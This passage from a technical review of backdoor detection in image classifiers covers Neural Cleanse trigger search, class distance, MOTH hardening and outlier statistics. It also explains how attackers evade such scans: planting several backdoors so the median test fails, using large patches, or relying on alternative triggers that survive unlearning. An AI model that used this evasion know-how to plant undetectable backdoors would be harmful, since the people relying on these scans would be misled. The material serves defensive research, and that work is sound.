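Here, x is an image with label a, T is a transformation that makes the model assign label b to images with label a, and E is the average over those images. For triggers that are the same for every image, the distance is the L1 norm of the mask.

To measure this distance, Tao and colleagues take 100 random validation images of the source label and use the Neural Cleanse search to find the smallest trigger that flips 90% of them to the target. They run the search three times from different random starting points and keep the smallest result, so a bad local optimum is less likely to inflate the distance.

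The choice of images affects the measured distance a little. Across 100 different sets of 100 images, the distance for a CIFAR-10 model averaged 57.48 over all pairs of labels, with a standard deviation of 4.56. With 200 images per set, the average rose to 61.31, as expected when a single pattern has to work on more images.

### In what sense it is a distance

Class distance may differ between the two directions, and going through a third class may be shorter than going directly, so it need not be a distance in the mathematical sense.

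In the CIFAR-10 model, moving cars to "deer" took a trigger of size 92, but moving deer to "car" took only 61. Moving frogs to "bird" took 33, and moving birds to "frog" took 51. The source label seems to matter a lot, since the average distance to the nine possible targets was 78 from cars and 45 from planes. This fits the digit experiments, where the trigger's size came mainly from moving inputs away from their source label.

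The rule about third points is called the triangle inequality, and here it would require that ‖a → c‖ ≤ ‖a → b‖ + ‖b → c‖. Stamping an image with the trigger from a to b and then the one from b to c doesn't prove this, because the search found the second trigger using real images of b. If a is "car" and b is "bird", the second trigger was found using real birds and may do nothing on a photograph of a car stamped with the first. All the average distances in the CIFAR-10 model satisfy the triangle inequality, but nothing ensures that another model's will.

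Neither failure affects Neural Cleanse, which only compares sizes across labels and never adds or reverses them. It is more sensitive to how trigger size measures change to the image. The mask norm ignores colour, so a white patch counts as much over a white sky, where it changes nothing, as over a black car.

Area and opacity are also interchangeable, so a 5% tint over a whole photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has almost the same size as a solid block of 50 by 50 pixels, though few people would call those changes equally large. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *DECK*, a follow-up by the same group, that counting changed pixels is useless for attacks that alter nearly all of them, because every distance then equals the number of pixels in the image. They instead pass the original and altered images through a separate, already trained network and measure how much its internal features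 differ. By that measure, the distance was small for a slight change of colour tone that made a classifier label fish as birds.

Even for the same kind of trigger, the measured distance depends on the search method. For another CIFAR-10 model, Tao and colleagues measured an average class distance of 60.67 with the Neural Cleanse search and 166.12 with the search from the scanner ABS, which either replaces a pixel completely or leaves it unchanged. Both searches ranked this model and three retrained versions of it in the same order. This supports comparing sizes found by the same search, but sizes found by different searches are not directly comparable.

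### The hardest source label

Class distance concerns a single pair of labels, whereas the basic form of Neural Cleanse looks for one trigger that works on images of all other labels. The two are related by another inequality:

δ(∀→t) ≥ max over s of ‖s → t‖

A trigger that flips images from every source label to the target label t also flips images from any one of them, so it can't be smaller than the smallest trigger that works for that label alone. This holds for every source label, including the one furthest from t. A scan of labels therefore measures how hard it is to flip images from the furthest source label, not the nearest.

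The following table shows the nearest and furthest source label for each target in the clean CIFAR-10 model, taken from Tao and colleagues' averages over 100 sets of images.

| Target label | Nearest source | Furthest source |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | ship, 33 | frog, 70 |
| Car | plane, 45 | horse, 74 |
| Bird | frog, 33 | car, 77 |
| Cat | dog, 38 | car, 81 |
| Deer | cat, 40 | car, 92 |
| Dog | cat, 32 | car, 78 |
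| Frog | cat, 41 | car, 77 |
| Horse | plane, 49 | car, 89 |
| Ship | plane, 41 | car, 85 |
| Truck | ship, 49 | horse, 65 |

A trigger of size 32 turns most cats into dogs, but a trigger that turns everything into a dog must also work on cars, which takes a size of at least 78. Scanning labels instead of pairs helps the gap assumption hold, because the smallest trigger for any pair is 32, while no label can have an all-to-one trigger smaller than about 65. A planted trigger of size 16 therefore stands out more in a scan of labels. However, this scan can miss a backdoor for a single source label, because it searches for a trigger that works on all the other labels too.

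The all-to-one size can also be larger than any pair distance. In the toy model, suppose images of one source label are classified as the target only when a trigger changes ten specific pixels at the top, and images of another only when it changes ten specific pixels at the bottom. Each pair distance is 10, but a trigger that works for both source labels must change 20 pixels.

Wang and colleagues note that uninfected labels have larger triggers in models with more labels, which allows a scan to detect larger planted triggers. The inequality may explain this, since a longer list of labels is more likely to include one that is very far from the target. But the inequality is exact only if the trigger has to flip every image. With a threshold of 99% and 1,283 equally common labels, the search can succeed even if the trigger fails on every image from the 12 labels that are hardest to flip.

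### Moving labels further apart

Tao and colleagues found that the distance between labels, as measured by trigger size, often doesn't match how similar the labels look to people. In an ImageNet model from a widely used repository, which nobody had tampered with, turtles were closer to birds than dogs were to cats. A trigger of size 615 made the model classify more than 90% of turtles as birds, while making it classify dogs as cats took a trigger of size 1,058. These sizes add up the red, green and blue channels, so they correspond to about 205 and 353 pixels out of 50,176.

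They suspect that the model relies too heavily on simple visual features of birds, which a small patch can imitate. The comparison covers only a few pairs in one model. The CIFAR-10 distances look more sensible: cats and dogs are the closest pair, and trucks are the closest target for cars. Still, class distance describes the boundaries of a particular model, which depend on how it was trained.

Further training can therefore change these distances. Tao and colleagues' method, MOTH, picks two labels and finds a small trigger in each direction. It stamps these triggers on images of the two labels and trains the model to keep classifying the stamped images correctly. It then picks another pair, favouring pairs whose distances are growing fastest. Training on both directions at once turned out to be important, because when the researchers trained on one at a time, the distance from planes to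 deer shrank for a while as the distance from deer to planes grew.

The table compares several ways of training the same network on CIFAR-10. "Repair" means retraining the model with the smallest trigger that Neural Cleanse finds, and adversarial training means training on images with small changes chosen to fool the model.

| Training | Accuracy | Average class distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52% | 53.49 |
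| Ordinary, then Neural Cleanse repair | 89.95% | 60.57 |
| Ordinary, then all-to-one triggers | 90.57% | 93.54 |
| Ordinary, then MOTH | 90.34% | 109.70 |
| Adversarial | 74.87% | 209.59 |
| Adversarial, then MOTH | 74.04% | 270.57 |

MOTH roughly doubled the distances for about one percentage point of accuracy. Adversarial training produced much larger distances but cost almost 17 points. Over five models trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, MOTH raised class distance by 112.88% on average. (The paper's abstract puts the average over all its experiments at 177.63%, and its conclusion at 149.9%.)

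MOTH trains against triggers from the same kind of search that later measures the distance, so the model might have learned only to resist that search. The measurements with ABS are evidence against this. For the model where the two searches gave 60.67 and 166.12, MOTH raised the distances to 121.64 and 490.25.

Some labels can't move very far apart. In one traffic-sign model from the TrojAI contests, two signs differed only by an arrow. MOTH increased the distance between them from 1,842 to 3,964, which was still less than 4,215, the size of the planted trigger that Tao and colleagues used for comparison.

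Larger distances between uninfected labels widen the gap that Neural Cleanse relies on. To test this, Tao and colleagues applied MOTH to 32 clean models that the leading scanner in the fourth TrojAI contest had wrongly flagged. The scanner then flagged only six. It necessarily kept all its correct detections, because the researchers had left the backdoored models unchanged.

Someone scanning models couldn't do the same, because they don't know which models are clean. They also can't apply MOTH to every model before scanning, because its training removes planted backdoors too. In 59 backdoored models, it reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to 1% on average. Tao and colleagues instead suggest that developers harden their models before release and publish the class distances. If somebody later planted a backdoor in such a model, the distance to the backdoor's target label would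 drop well below the published figure.

*FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) applies class distance to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and some may be attackers. Honest participants measure the distances between labels and train the model to resist the triggers they recover. When attackers took part in every round, this reduced their success rate to around 15%, while most other defences left it at 100%.

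### A distance between tasks

Reese and colleagues also describe a distance that doesn't require searching for triggers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) had proposed it in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* to predict how detectable a backdoor is. It treats a task as a probability distribution over image-label pairs, and compares the distribution a clean model learns with the one the attacker wants the backdoored model to learn. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of pairs, so it lies between 0 and 1. It depends on how many images the backdoor affects, how much the attacker over-represents triggered images, how unlikely such images are in ordinary data, and how much the two models' outputs on them differ. Trigger size matters only indirectly, because a larger change usually makes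 an image less likely. Tang and colleagues compared six attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the BadNets patch changed the images least, by 2.37 in L2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes), yet had a task distance of 0.98, scaled so that the maximum is about 1. An attack they designed to keep the two tasks similar changed the images more, by 3.13, but had a task distance of 0.37.

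## How trigger sizes become a flagged label

Once the search has run for every label, Neural Cleanse applies an outlier test to the trigger sizes to decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small.

### The anomaly index

Take an invented model with ten labels whose recovered triggers have these sizes:

15, 62, 70, 74, 78, 81, 85, 90, 96, 110

Because there are ten trigger sizes, the median is halfway between the middle two, 78 and 81, which is 79.5. Neural Cleanse then measures how far each size is from the median. The distance is 64.5 for the smallest trigger, 30.5 for the largest, and 1.5 for each of the middle two. The median of these ten distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The two middle distances are 9.5 and 10.5, so the MAD is 10.

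For a label with trigger size s, the anomaly index is

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 scales the index to approximate standard deviations. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745 ≈ 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. An index of 2 therefore means that a trigger's size is roughly two standard deviations from the median.

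The smallest trigger in the example has an index of 64.5 / 14.826 = 4.35. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. The label with size 110 has an index of 2.06 but isn't flagged, because a large trigger only means that the label is hard to reach. For this model, the rule flags any label with a trigger size below 49.8.

The mean and standard deviation would work less well because the outlier distorts both. In the example, the mean is 76.1 and the standard deviation is 25.4, so the label with size 15 lies only 2.4 standard deviations below the mean. The tiny trigger inflates the standard deviation it is measured against, but it barely affects the MAD, which is the median of the distances.

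If the 15 were 50 instead, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would fall to 29.5 / 14.826 = 1.99. The test would then pass the model as clean, although that trigger would still clearly be the smallest of the ten.

Whether an infected label is flagged depends on the spread of the ordinary labels' trigger sizes as well as the size of its own trigger. A trigger can't be smaller than zero, so the highest index a small trigger can reach is the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. If the MAD is more than about 34% of the median, that maximum is below 2, and the test can't flag any label for having a small trigger.

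### Several infected labels

The test assumes that most labels are uninfected. Suppose the attacker plants three backdoors with different target labels, so that sizes of 14, 15 and 16 replace 15, 62 and 70. The median size is still 79.5, but three of the ten distances from it are now above 60, which raises their median, the MAD, to 13.5. The smallest trigger scores 3.3, and the test still flags all three labels. The same trigger would lie only 1.4 standard deviations below the mean.

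With a fourth backdoor, of size 17 instead of 74, the MAD rises to 23.5 and the highest index drops to 1.9. The test flags nothing, even though the sizes form two clearly separate groups, 14 to 17 and 78 to 110. With a fifth backdoor, of size 18 instead of 78, the median falls between the groups, and the smallest trigger has an index of 0.7.

Wang and colleagues measured this limit by planting backdoors with separate triggers in distinct colours, each leading to its own target label.

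| Model | Labels | Most infected labels the test could handle | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |

The invented model breaks at the same point as the digit model, partly because of the numbers chosen for it. The test can handle fewer infected labels when the uninfected sizes vary more. Suppose a model has many labels, the uninfected sizes follow a normal distribution, and the infected ones all lie far below. With very few infected labels, the cutoff is two standard deviations below the uninfected mean. By this report's calculation, it moves to about 3.0 standard deviations below when 18.6% of labels are infected, 4.2 at 30%, and 5.7 at 37%. Since sizes can't be negative, the test can work at 30% infection only if the standard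 deviation is below about a quarter of the mean. The traffic-sign model may have the lowest limit because its sizes vary more.

When the test failed on the traffic signs, the search still produced a smaller trigger for every infected label than for any uninfected one, and the recovered triggers looked similar to the planted ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the triggers by eye or retrain the model against the recovered triggers of all its labels. This retraining cut the average attack success rate to 2.83% in a traffic-sign model with a backdoor to every label.

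Attackers also have less reason to plant only a few backdoors than Wang and colleagues assume, since planting more than eight in the traffic-sign model makes this test less likely to find them. The digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could even hold a trigger for every label without losing accuracy. Triggers became clearly less reliable only on YouTube Face, once more than 15.6% of labels were infected.

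One remedy is to leave out the suspiciously small triggers when calculating the median and MAD. Without the four small triggers, the median is 87.5 and the MAD is 7.5, and the trigger of size 17 scores 6.3. But leaving out the smallest sizes makes them look extreme even in a clean model. If a clean model's ten sizes were 62, 66, 70, 74, 78, 81, 85, 90, 96 and 110, the smallest would score 1.2 in the ordinary test and 2.3 with the four smallest left out.

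The scanner therefore needs another way to identify suspect labels. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) looks for pairs of source and target labels whose triggers work for each other. It recovers a trigger for one pair, stamps it on images of another pair's source label, and counts how many the model classifies as that second pair's target. Pairs that share a planted trigger should score highly in both directions. The method sets the high-scoring pairs aside and computes the median and MAD from the rest.

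### What an index of 2 means

Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. They interpret an index above 3, which all six of their backdoored models had, as a probability above 99.7%. Qiu and colleagues extend this interpretation to whole models, treating a model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor.

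The normal distribution doesn't support either reading. It implies that about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the centre, half of them on the low side, so an uninfected label has about a 2.3% chance of being flagged. This is different from the probability that a flagged label has a backdoor. It also applies to a single label, while the verdict on the model depends on all of them.

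The table shows how the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of labels. The figures were calculated for this report, not taken from the papers. They assume that trigger sizes are independent and normally distributed, and that the median and MAD match the true centre and spread.

| Labels | Clean models with at least one false flag | Average false flags per model | Threshold that would keep false alarms to 5% of clean models |
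|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 0.2 | 2.57 |
| 43 | 63% | 1.0 | 3.04 |
| 65 | 78% | 1.5 | 3.16 |
| 1,283 | practically all | 29 | 3.94 |

For ten labels, 21% is probably too low, because a MAD computed from only ten values is a rough estimate that tends to be too small, which inflates the index.

Suppose a company scans 100 models, each with ten labels. Ten of the models have a backdoor, and the test catches all ten. It will also flag about 19 of the 90 clean models, so a flagged model has about a 35% chance of containing a backdoor.

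Results on real models only partly fit the calculation. In the backdoored YouTube Face model, Wang and colleagues found 23 false flags, not far from the 29 expected. The shortened scan, which ran the full search on only 200 labels, gave nine. But the highest index was below 2 in all their clean models, including the clean YouTube Face model. If that model's 1,283 trigger sizes had been independent and normally distributed, the chance of a highest index below 2 would have been less than one in a trillion.

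So the sizes in that model did not follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trigger sizes are non-negative and asymmetric, and cite later work showing that the MAD can be used on asymmetric distributions too. The MAD is still a sensible measure of spread for these distributions, but an index of 2 no longer corresponds to any particular percentage. A distribution with a long tail of large sizes and a short tail of small ones will produce few false flags, but real backdoors will also be easier to miss because the large sizes help widen the MAD.

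Wang and colleagues are not worried by the 23 false flags, because they regard these labels as more vulnerable than the rest and think the user should know about them. Retraining the model to resist their triggers reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. This approach suits someone who intends to repair the model anyway, but a customer deciding whether to reject a supplier's model needs to know whether anyone tampered with it.

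The thresholds in the last column of the table come from a formula in *UMD*. If N ordinary values follow a standard normal distribution, the largest exceeds θ with probability 1 − Φ(θ)ᴺ, where Φ(θ) is the share of the distribution below θ. Setting this probability to β gives

θ = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

and the table uses β = 0.05. Xiang and colleagues point out that with any constant threshold, a false detection becomes practically certain as N grows.

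A stricter threshold also misses more backdoors. Corrected for YouTube Face's 1,283 labels, the threshold is 3.94, so the test would have narrowly missed the infected label, which scored 3.91 in the full scan and 3.92 in the shortened one.

The correction also can't help if clean models contain extreme values that a normal distribution wouldn't produce. Xiang and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method that applied a MAD test directly to the trigger sizes of all pairs of CIFAR-10 labels. It flagged all ten of their clean models because some pairs in clean models have very small triggers, and changing the confidence level did not solve the problem.

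### Testing the smallest of many

Another approach builds the number of labels into the test. It computes the probability that the smallest trigger in a clean model would be at least as small as the one observed. This probability is called an order-statistic p-value because the minimum of a sample is an order statistic.

The simplest form appears in *L-RED* (2020). It has four steps:

1. Replace each trigger size with its reciprocal, so that the smallest trigger has the largest value, r_max.
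2. Fit a distribution to the reciprocals of all the other labels. *L-RED* uses a Gamma distribution, which covers positive values and has a longer tail on the right. Let G(r) be the share of this distribution below r.
3. Compute p = 1 − G(r_max)ᴷ, where K is the number of labels.
4. Report a backdoor if p is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.05.

The exponent accounts for the number of labels. One ordinary value falls below r_max with probability G(r_max), so K independent values all fall below it with probability G(r_max)ᴷ. If r_max is larger than 99% of the fitted distribution, p is about 10% for a model with ten labels and about 35% for one with 43, so neither model counts as suspicious.

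In the invented model with the trigger of size 50, the Gamma distribution fitted to the other nine labels' trigger sizes gives p ≈ 0.5%, so this test flags the label that the anomaly index missed at 1.99. But the test misses the model with three infected labels, whose triggers have sizes 14, 15 and 16, although the anomaly index caught it easily. The fit leaves out only the smallest trigger, so the other two small ones stretch the distribution and raise p to about 20%.

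*Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers* (2021) describes the same weakness in a test on pairs of labels. A backdoor planted for one source label often works on inputs from other labels too. Several pairs with the same target can therefore be abnormal, and leaving out only the most extreme pair biases the fit.

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) deals with this by leaving more values out of the fit. For every ordered pair of labels, the method searches for a small change to add to the pixel values. With K labels, there are K(K − 1) pairs, and a backdoor with one target label can affect at most K − 1 of them, so the method leaves out the K − 1 largest reciprocals. For ten labels, the fit uses 81 of the 90 pairs.

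Some or all of the nine missing pairs may be perfectly ordinary, though, and a distribution fitted to the other 81 as if they were the full set would be too narrow. Xiang and colleagues account for this by treating the 81 values as the part of a larger distribution that lies below a cutoff. They fit that part, work out the full distribution from it, and compute

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

In a clean model, p should be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.05 should flag 5% of clean models regardless of how many labels they have.

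A variant in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tests each candidate target label separately. For each one, it leaves out all K − 1 pairs that lead to that label, fits the distribution to the rest, and computes a p-value for the largest reciprocal among those left out. This gives K p-values, and a further test checks whether the lowest is too low to be chance across K tries. For ten labels and a lowest p-value of 0.02, the final p-value is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so no label is flagged.

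In practice, the false-alarm rate has not matched the expected 5%. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, trained ten clean models on each of three datasets and scanned every model five times from different random starting points. They ran Neural Cleanse and the 2019 pairwise method with their default settings. The table compares the share of these scans that wrongly reported a backdoor with the share calculated above for an index threshold of 2.

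| Dataset | Labels | Calculated for an index above 2 | Neural Cleanse, measured | Pairwise order-statistic test, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 28% | 38% |
| TinyImageNet (subset) | 40 | 60% | 90% | 0% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 63% | 38% | 58% |

*UMD* compared Neural Cleanse with the order-statistic test, with both set to a 5% false-alarm rate. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 40% of clean CIFAR-10 models and 10% of clean traffic-sign models. The order-statistic test wrongly flagged 30% and 80%, respectively. In tests by Qiu and colleagues on four large architectures, Neural Cleanse flagged none of the four clean CIFAR-10 models but two of the four clean traffic-sign models.

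These rates vary so much between teams, even on the same dataset, that the number of labels can't be the main cause. The samples are small, and the teams used different architectures and different images in the search. Both tests also depend on an assumption about how trigger sizes vary in a clean model, and a few labels with naturally small triggers are enough to violate it.

### Two or three labels

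The anomaly index cannot detect a backdoor in a model with only two labels. The median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both are the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, for any two different sizes, whether they are 2 and 900 or 70 and 71. Qiu and colleagues give this proof and conclude that Neural Cleanse classifies every two-label model as clean.

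With three labels of sizes a < b < c, the median is b, and the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps, b − a and c − b. The test flags a only if the lower gap is at least about 2.97 times the upper one. The result then depends largely on how close together the two larger triggers happen to be:

| Trigger sizes | Lower gap | Upper gap | Index of the smallest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 70, 74 | 55 | 4 | 9.3 | flagged |
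| 15, 62, 90 | 47 | 28 | 1.1 | passed |
| 62, 74, 78 | 12 | 4 | 2.02 | flagged |

If the ten-label example is a reliable guide, the second model almost certainly has a backdoor. The third model looks ordinary. By another calculation made for this report, the test flags a clean model 23% of the time if its three trigger sizes are independent draws from the same normal distribution.

An order-statistic test also works poorly with few labels, because it needs enough ordinary values to fit a distribution. With two labels, leaving one out leaves a single value. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scans language models used as classifiers, and computes an order-statistic p-value only when there are about five or more labels. With fewer, it compares the most suspicious label with a fixed threshold. It measures the model's confidence in the candidate label, which has the same range for every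 model.

A fixed threshold for trigger size is hard to set. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, compared mask sizes across two-label models trained on different datasets. Within one dataset, a threshold could separate infected from uninfected labels fairly well. But both kinds of label had larger masks in models for 96 by 96 pixel images than in those for 32 by 32, so no single threshold worked for all the models. Choosing a threshold for a new task would require models already known to be clean or infected.

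The scanner computes a quantity called expected transferability separately for each label. It takes a clean image, finds a small change that moves it to the other label, and applies the same change to the other images with the original label. It repeats the search from several random starting points and counts how many of those other images move at least once. Expected transferability is the share of other images moved, averaged over all choices of the initial image.

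The threshold is always 1/2. For two random images of the same label, let P_both be the probability that each image's change also works on the other, and P_neither the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, the change works in one direction only, and each direction is equally likely. The expected transferability is therefore

P_both + ½ (1 − P_both − P_neither) = ½ + ½ (P_both − P_neither)

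It exceeds 1/2 exactly when P_both is larger than P_neither. In a clean model, a minimal change for one image usually fails on another, so P_neither should be larger. With a backdoor, the same small trigger works on both images, so P_both should be larger. The claim about clean models is empirical rather than proven, and Xiang and colleagues found support for it in most of the image pairs they checked.

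For patch triggers, the method used the Neural Cleanse search with 20 clean images per label. It found every target label in 103 of 105 backdoored two-label models and wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean ones. For triggers that add small changes to pixel values, it used a search designed for them, found every target label in 136 of 145 backdoored models, and flagged none of the 145 clean ones.

Because the method judges each label separately, additional infected labels don't make the others harder to flag. Xiang and colleagues also trained models on the full versions of three datasets, with one, two or three additive backdoors. The highest expected transferability was between 0.65 and 0.99 in the nine backdoored models and at most 0.27 in the three clean ones.

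## How well the method finds small patches, by dataset and trigger size

Wang and colleagues built Neural Cleanse to find small, solid patches that work on images of any label, and most of their 2019 experiments used such patches. Neural Cleanse found them reliably unless they were quite large. Other teams later got much worse results in similar tests, sometimes on nearly the same kind of model.

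### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues scanned six backdoored models. They trained four of them with the BadNets method, each with a randomly chosen target label. The trigger was a white square that covered 2% of a digit image, 1.6% of a traffic sign image, and about 1% of a face photograph.

The other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, come from the original Trojan Attack work. Trojan Square's trigger is a square in the corner, and Trojan Watermark's combines text and a symbol to resemble a watermark. Each trigger covers about 7% of the image.

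The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all their clean counterparts. The test flagged the correct label in every backdoored model, but it also raised 23 false flags on YouTube Face and one on Trojan Square.

The sample is only six backdoored models. Two of them, the Trojan models, started out as the same face recogniser, so there were only five different clean models. Detecting all six is also statistically compatible with a high miss rate. A method that missed 39% of such backdoors would still detect all six about 5% of the time.

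Neural Cleanse can also find patches that are not plain. When Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a noisy one, in which every pixel has a random colour, the method detected it on all four BadNets tasks. It also found triangles and checkerboards in their traffic-sign models.

### Comparing the recovered trigger with the planted one

A scan can flag the right label even if the trigger it reconstructs differs from the attacker's. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the two triggers by appearance, by the neurons they activate, and by whether training a model to ignore the reconstructed trigger also disables the attacker's.

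In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted square, though some pixels were missing for MNIST and PubFig. In the two Trojan models, it differed from the planted trigger in both location and appearance.

The researchers ranked the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer by how much their activation changed when a trigger was added to the image. The attack still worked when they set all but the top 1% of these neurons to zero. To measure the overlap between the two triggers, they found the top 1% for each and divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.89 means that the triggers share about 94% of their top neurons, and 0.10 means that they share about 19%.

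The unlearning test trained the model for one pass on a sample of the original training images, with the recovered trigger stamped on 20% of them and the correct labels kept. It then measured how often the planted trigger still worked. A control run repeated the training with clean images only.

| Model | Planted size | Recovered size | Neuron overlap | Planted trigger's success at first | After unlearning the recovered trigger | After training on clean images only |
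|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171 | 0.78 | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 3,481 | 311 | 0.10 | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 3,598 | 574 | 0.12 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

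In the BadNets models, the recovered trigger activates mostly the same neurons as the planted one. Unlearning the recovered trigger also disables the planted one, while the same amount of training on clean images hardly affects the planted trigger. These results are good evidence that the search found the planted backdoor. On PubFig, the recovered trigger activates the same backdoor even though it is less than a third the size of the planted one.

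The unlearning test is much less informative for the Trojan models. Training on clean images alone reduced the planted trigger's success to 10.9% in one and to zero in the other, so almost any further training would have damaged these backdoors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backdoors are fragile because the Trojan Attack depends on a few specific neurons, which ordinary training can easily reset.

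Disabling neurons, another repair method, shows the mismatch more clearly. In Trojan Square, Wang and colleagues disabled the 30% of neurons in the same layer that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. In the traffic-sign model, disabling 30% of the neurons reduced both triggers' success rates to nearly zero.

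The mismatch also affects filtering out triggered images while the model is in use. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects images that strongly activate the recovered trigger's top neurons. When set to reject 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images in each BadNets model, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

### Removing one trigger may leave others

An attacker can also plant several triggers for one label. Wang and colleagues planted nine in a traffic-sign model, each a white square in a different position, and a single scan found only one. They made the model unlearn that trigger and scanned again. After three rounds, each of the nine triggers worked on fewer than 5% of images.

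Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that even a backdoor with one planted trigger can be activated in many other ways. They look at the features inside the network, the numbers that an internal layer computes from an image. Let μ_trig be the average features of triggered images, and μ_clean the average for the same images without the trigger. The backdoor direction is

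d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

In one CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets trigger, moving the features of clean images along d, without changing the images, raised the average probability of the target label. It rose from about 7% to nearly 100% by the time the features had moved as far as the trigger moves them.

They then searched for other changes to the image that have the same effect. For each image x, they maximised

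J(x) = −ℓ(f(x), y) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

where ℓ is the cross-entropy for the target label y, φ(x) is the image's features, and β sets how strongly the search favours the backdoor direction. No pixel could change by more than an eighth of the brightness range. These alternative triggers worked on 99.8% of images in the CIFAR-10 model.

Abad and colleagues next trained models to ignore the planted trigger, as a defender would after a successful scan. For most attack types, the planted trigger's success rate fell almost to chance, but alternative triggers often still worked. They also tried BAN and NAD, two repair methods that don't require knowing the trigger. After BAN, the planted triggers worked on 8–21% of CIFAR-10 images and alternative triggers on 74–87%. After NAD, the figures were 7–10% and 63–85%.

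It is less clear whether these alternative triggers use what is left of the backdoor. Each is computed for a single image, and such adversarial changes can also fool clean models. An ordinary targeted attack, which ignores the backdoor direction, did just as well on the CIFAR-10 model, with 99.9% success. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate alone doesn't prove that an attack uses the backdoor, which is why they added the direction term. They say the strongest possible evidence would be a single alternative trigger that works across many images and models, but they leave the search for one to future work.

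A backdoor that many triggers can activate is easier for Neural Cleanse to detect, because the search can flag the right label by finding any small trigger that works, as it did in the Trojan models. The backdoor is also harder to remove, because other triggers may still work after a defender unlearns the one the search found.

### How large a patch can be

Wang and colleagues planted white squares from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 pixels in traffic-sign models to find the largest patch that Neural Cleanse can detect. The recovered trigger grew with the planted one. When the planted trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the recovered trigger was similar in size to those for uninfected labels, and the anomaly index fell below 2. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube faces.

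These limits depend on how large the uninfected labels' triggers are. If those triggers cover half the image, a patch that covers a third can still stand out. Wang and colleagues attribute the high limit on YouTube Face to its many labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic-sign model has four times as many labels as the digit model but almost the same limit. The tasks also differ in their images and networks.

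In a sample traffic-sign model that comes with the public code, the median trigger size is 64.5, and the outlier test flags labels with triggers smaller than about 38. A planted 6 by 6 square has a size of 36, so the smallest working trigger for its label must be below the cutoff. A 14 by 14 square has a size of 196, about three times the median. If uninfected labels in the size experiment had similar trigger sizes, the search must have found triggers much smaller than the large planted squares, as it did for PubFig. The method's success with large patches would then depend on models learning backdoors that respond to only part of the patch.

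An attacker can evade the test with a large enough patch, but people may notice it. A square covering a fifth of a traffic sign, for example, is hard to miss on the street. Visibility matters less if nobody looks at the images before the model processes them.

### TABOR's re-test

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, tested Neural Cleanse on a wider range of patches, using traffic signs and a 50-label subset of ImageNet. The trigger was either a plain square in the top left or bottom right corner, or a Firefox logo in the top right or bottom left. Each of these four combinations came in five sizes, from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels for traffic signs and from 20 by 20 to 100 by 100 for ImageNet. They scanned the resulting 20 backdoored models per dataset along with clean models.

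Neural Cleanse often reported no backdoor in models that had one. In one case it detected a backdoor but identified the wrong target label, and it also flagged a clean model. It did find some backdoors when the trigger's size, shape and position varied, so Guo and colleagues' own results don't fully support their conclusion that it "almost completely fails" under those conditions. It also correctly identified the target label, with no false flags, in a face model with a Trojan Attack backdoor and in two deeper networks.

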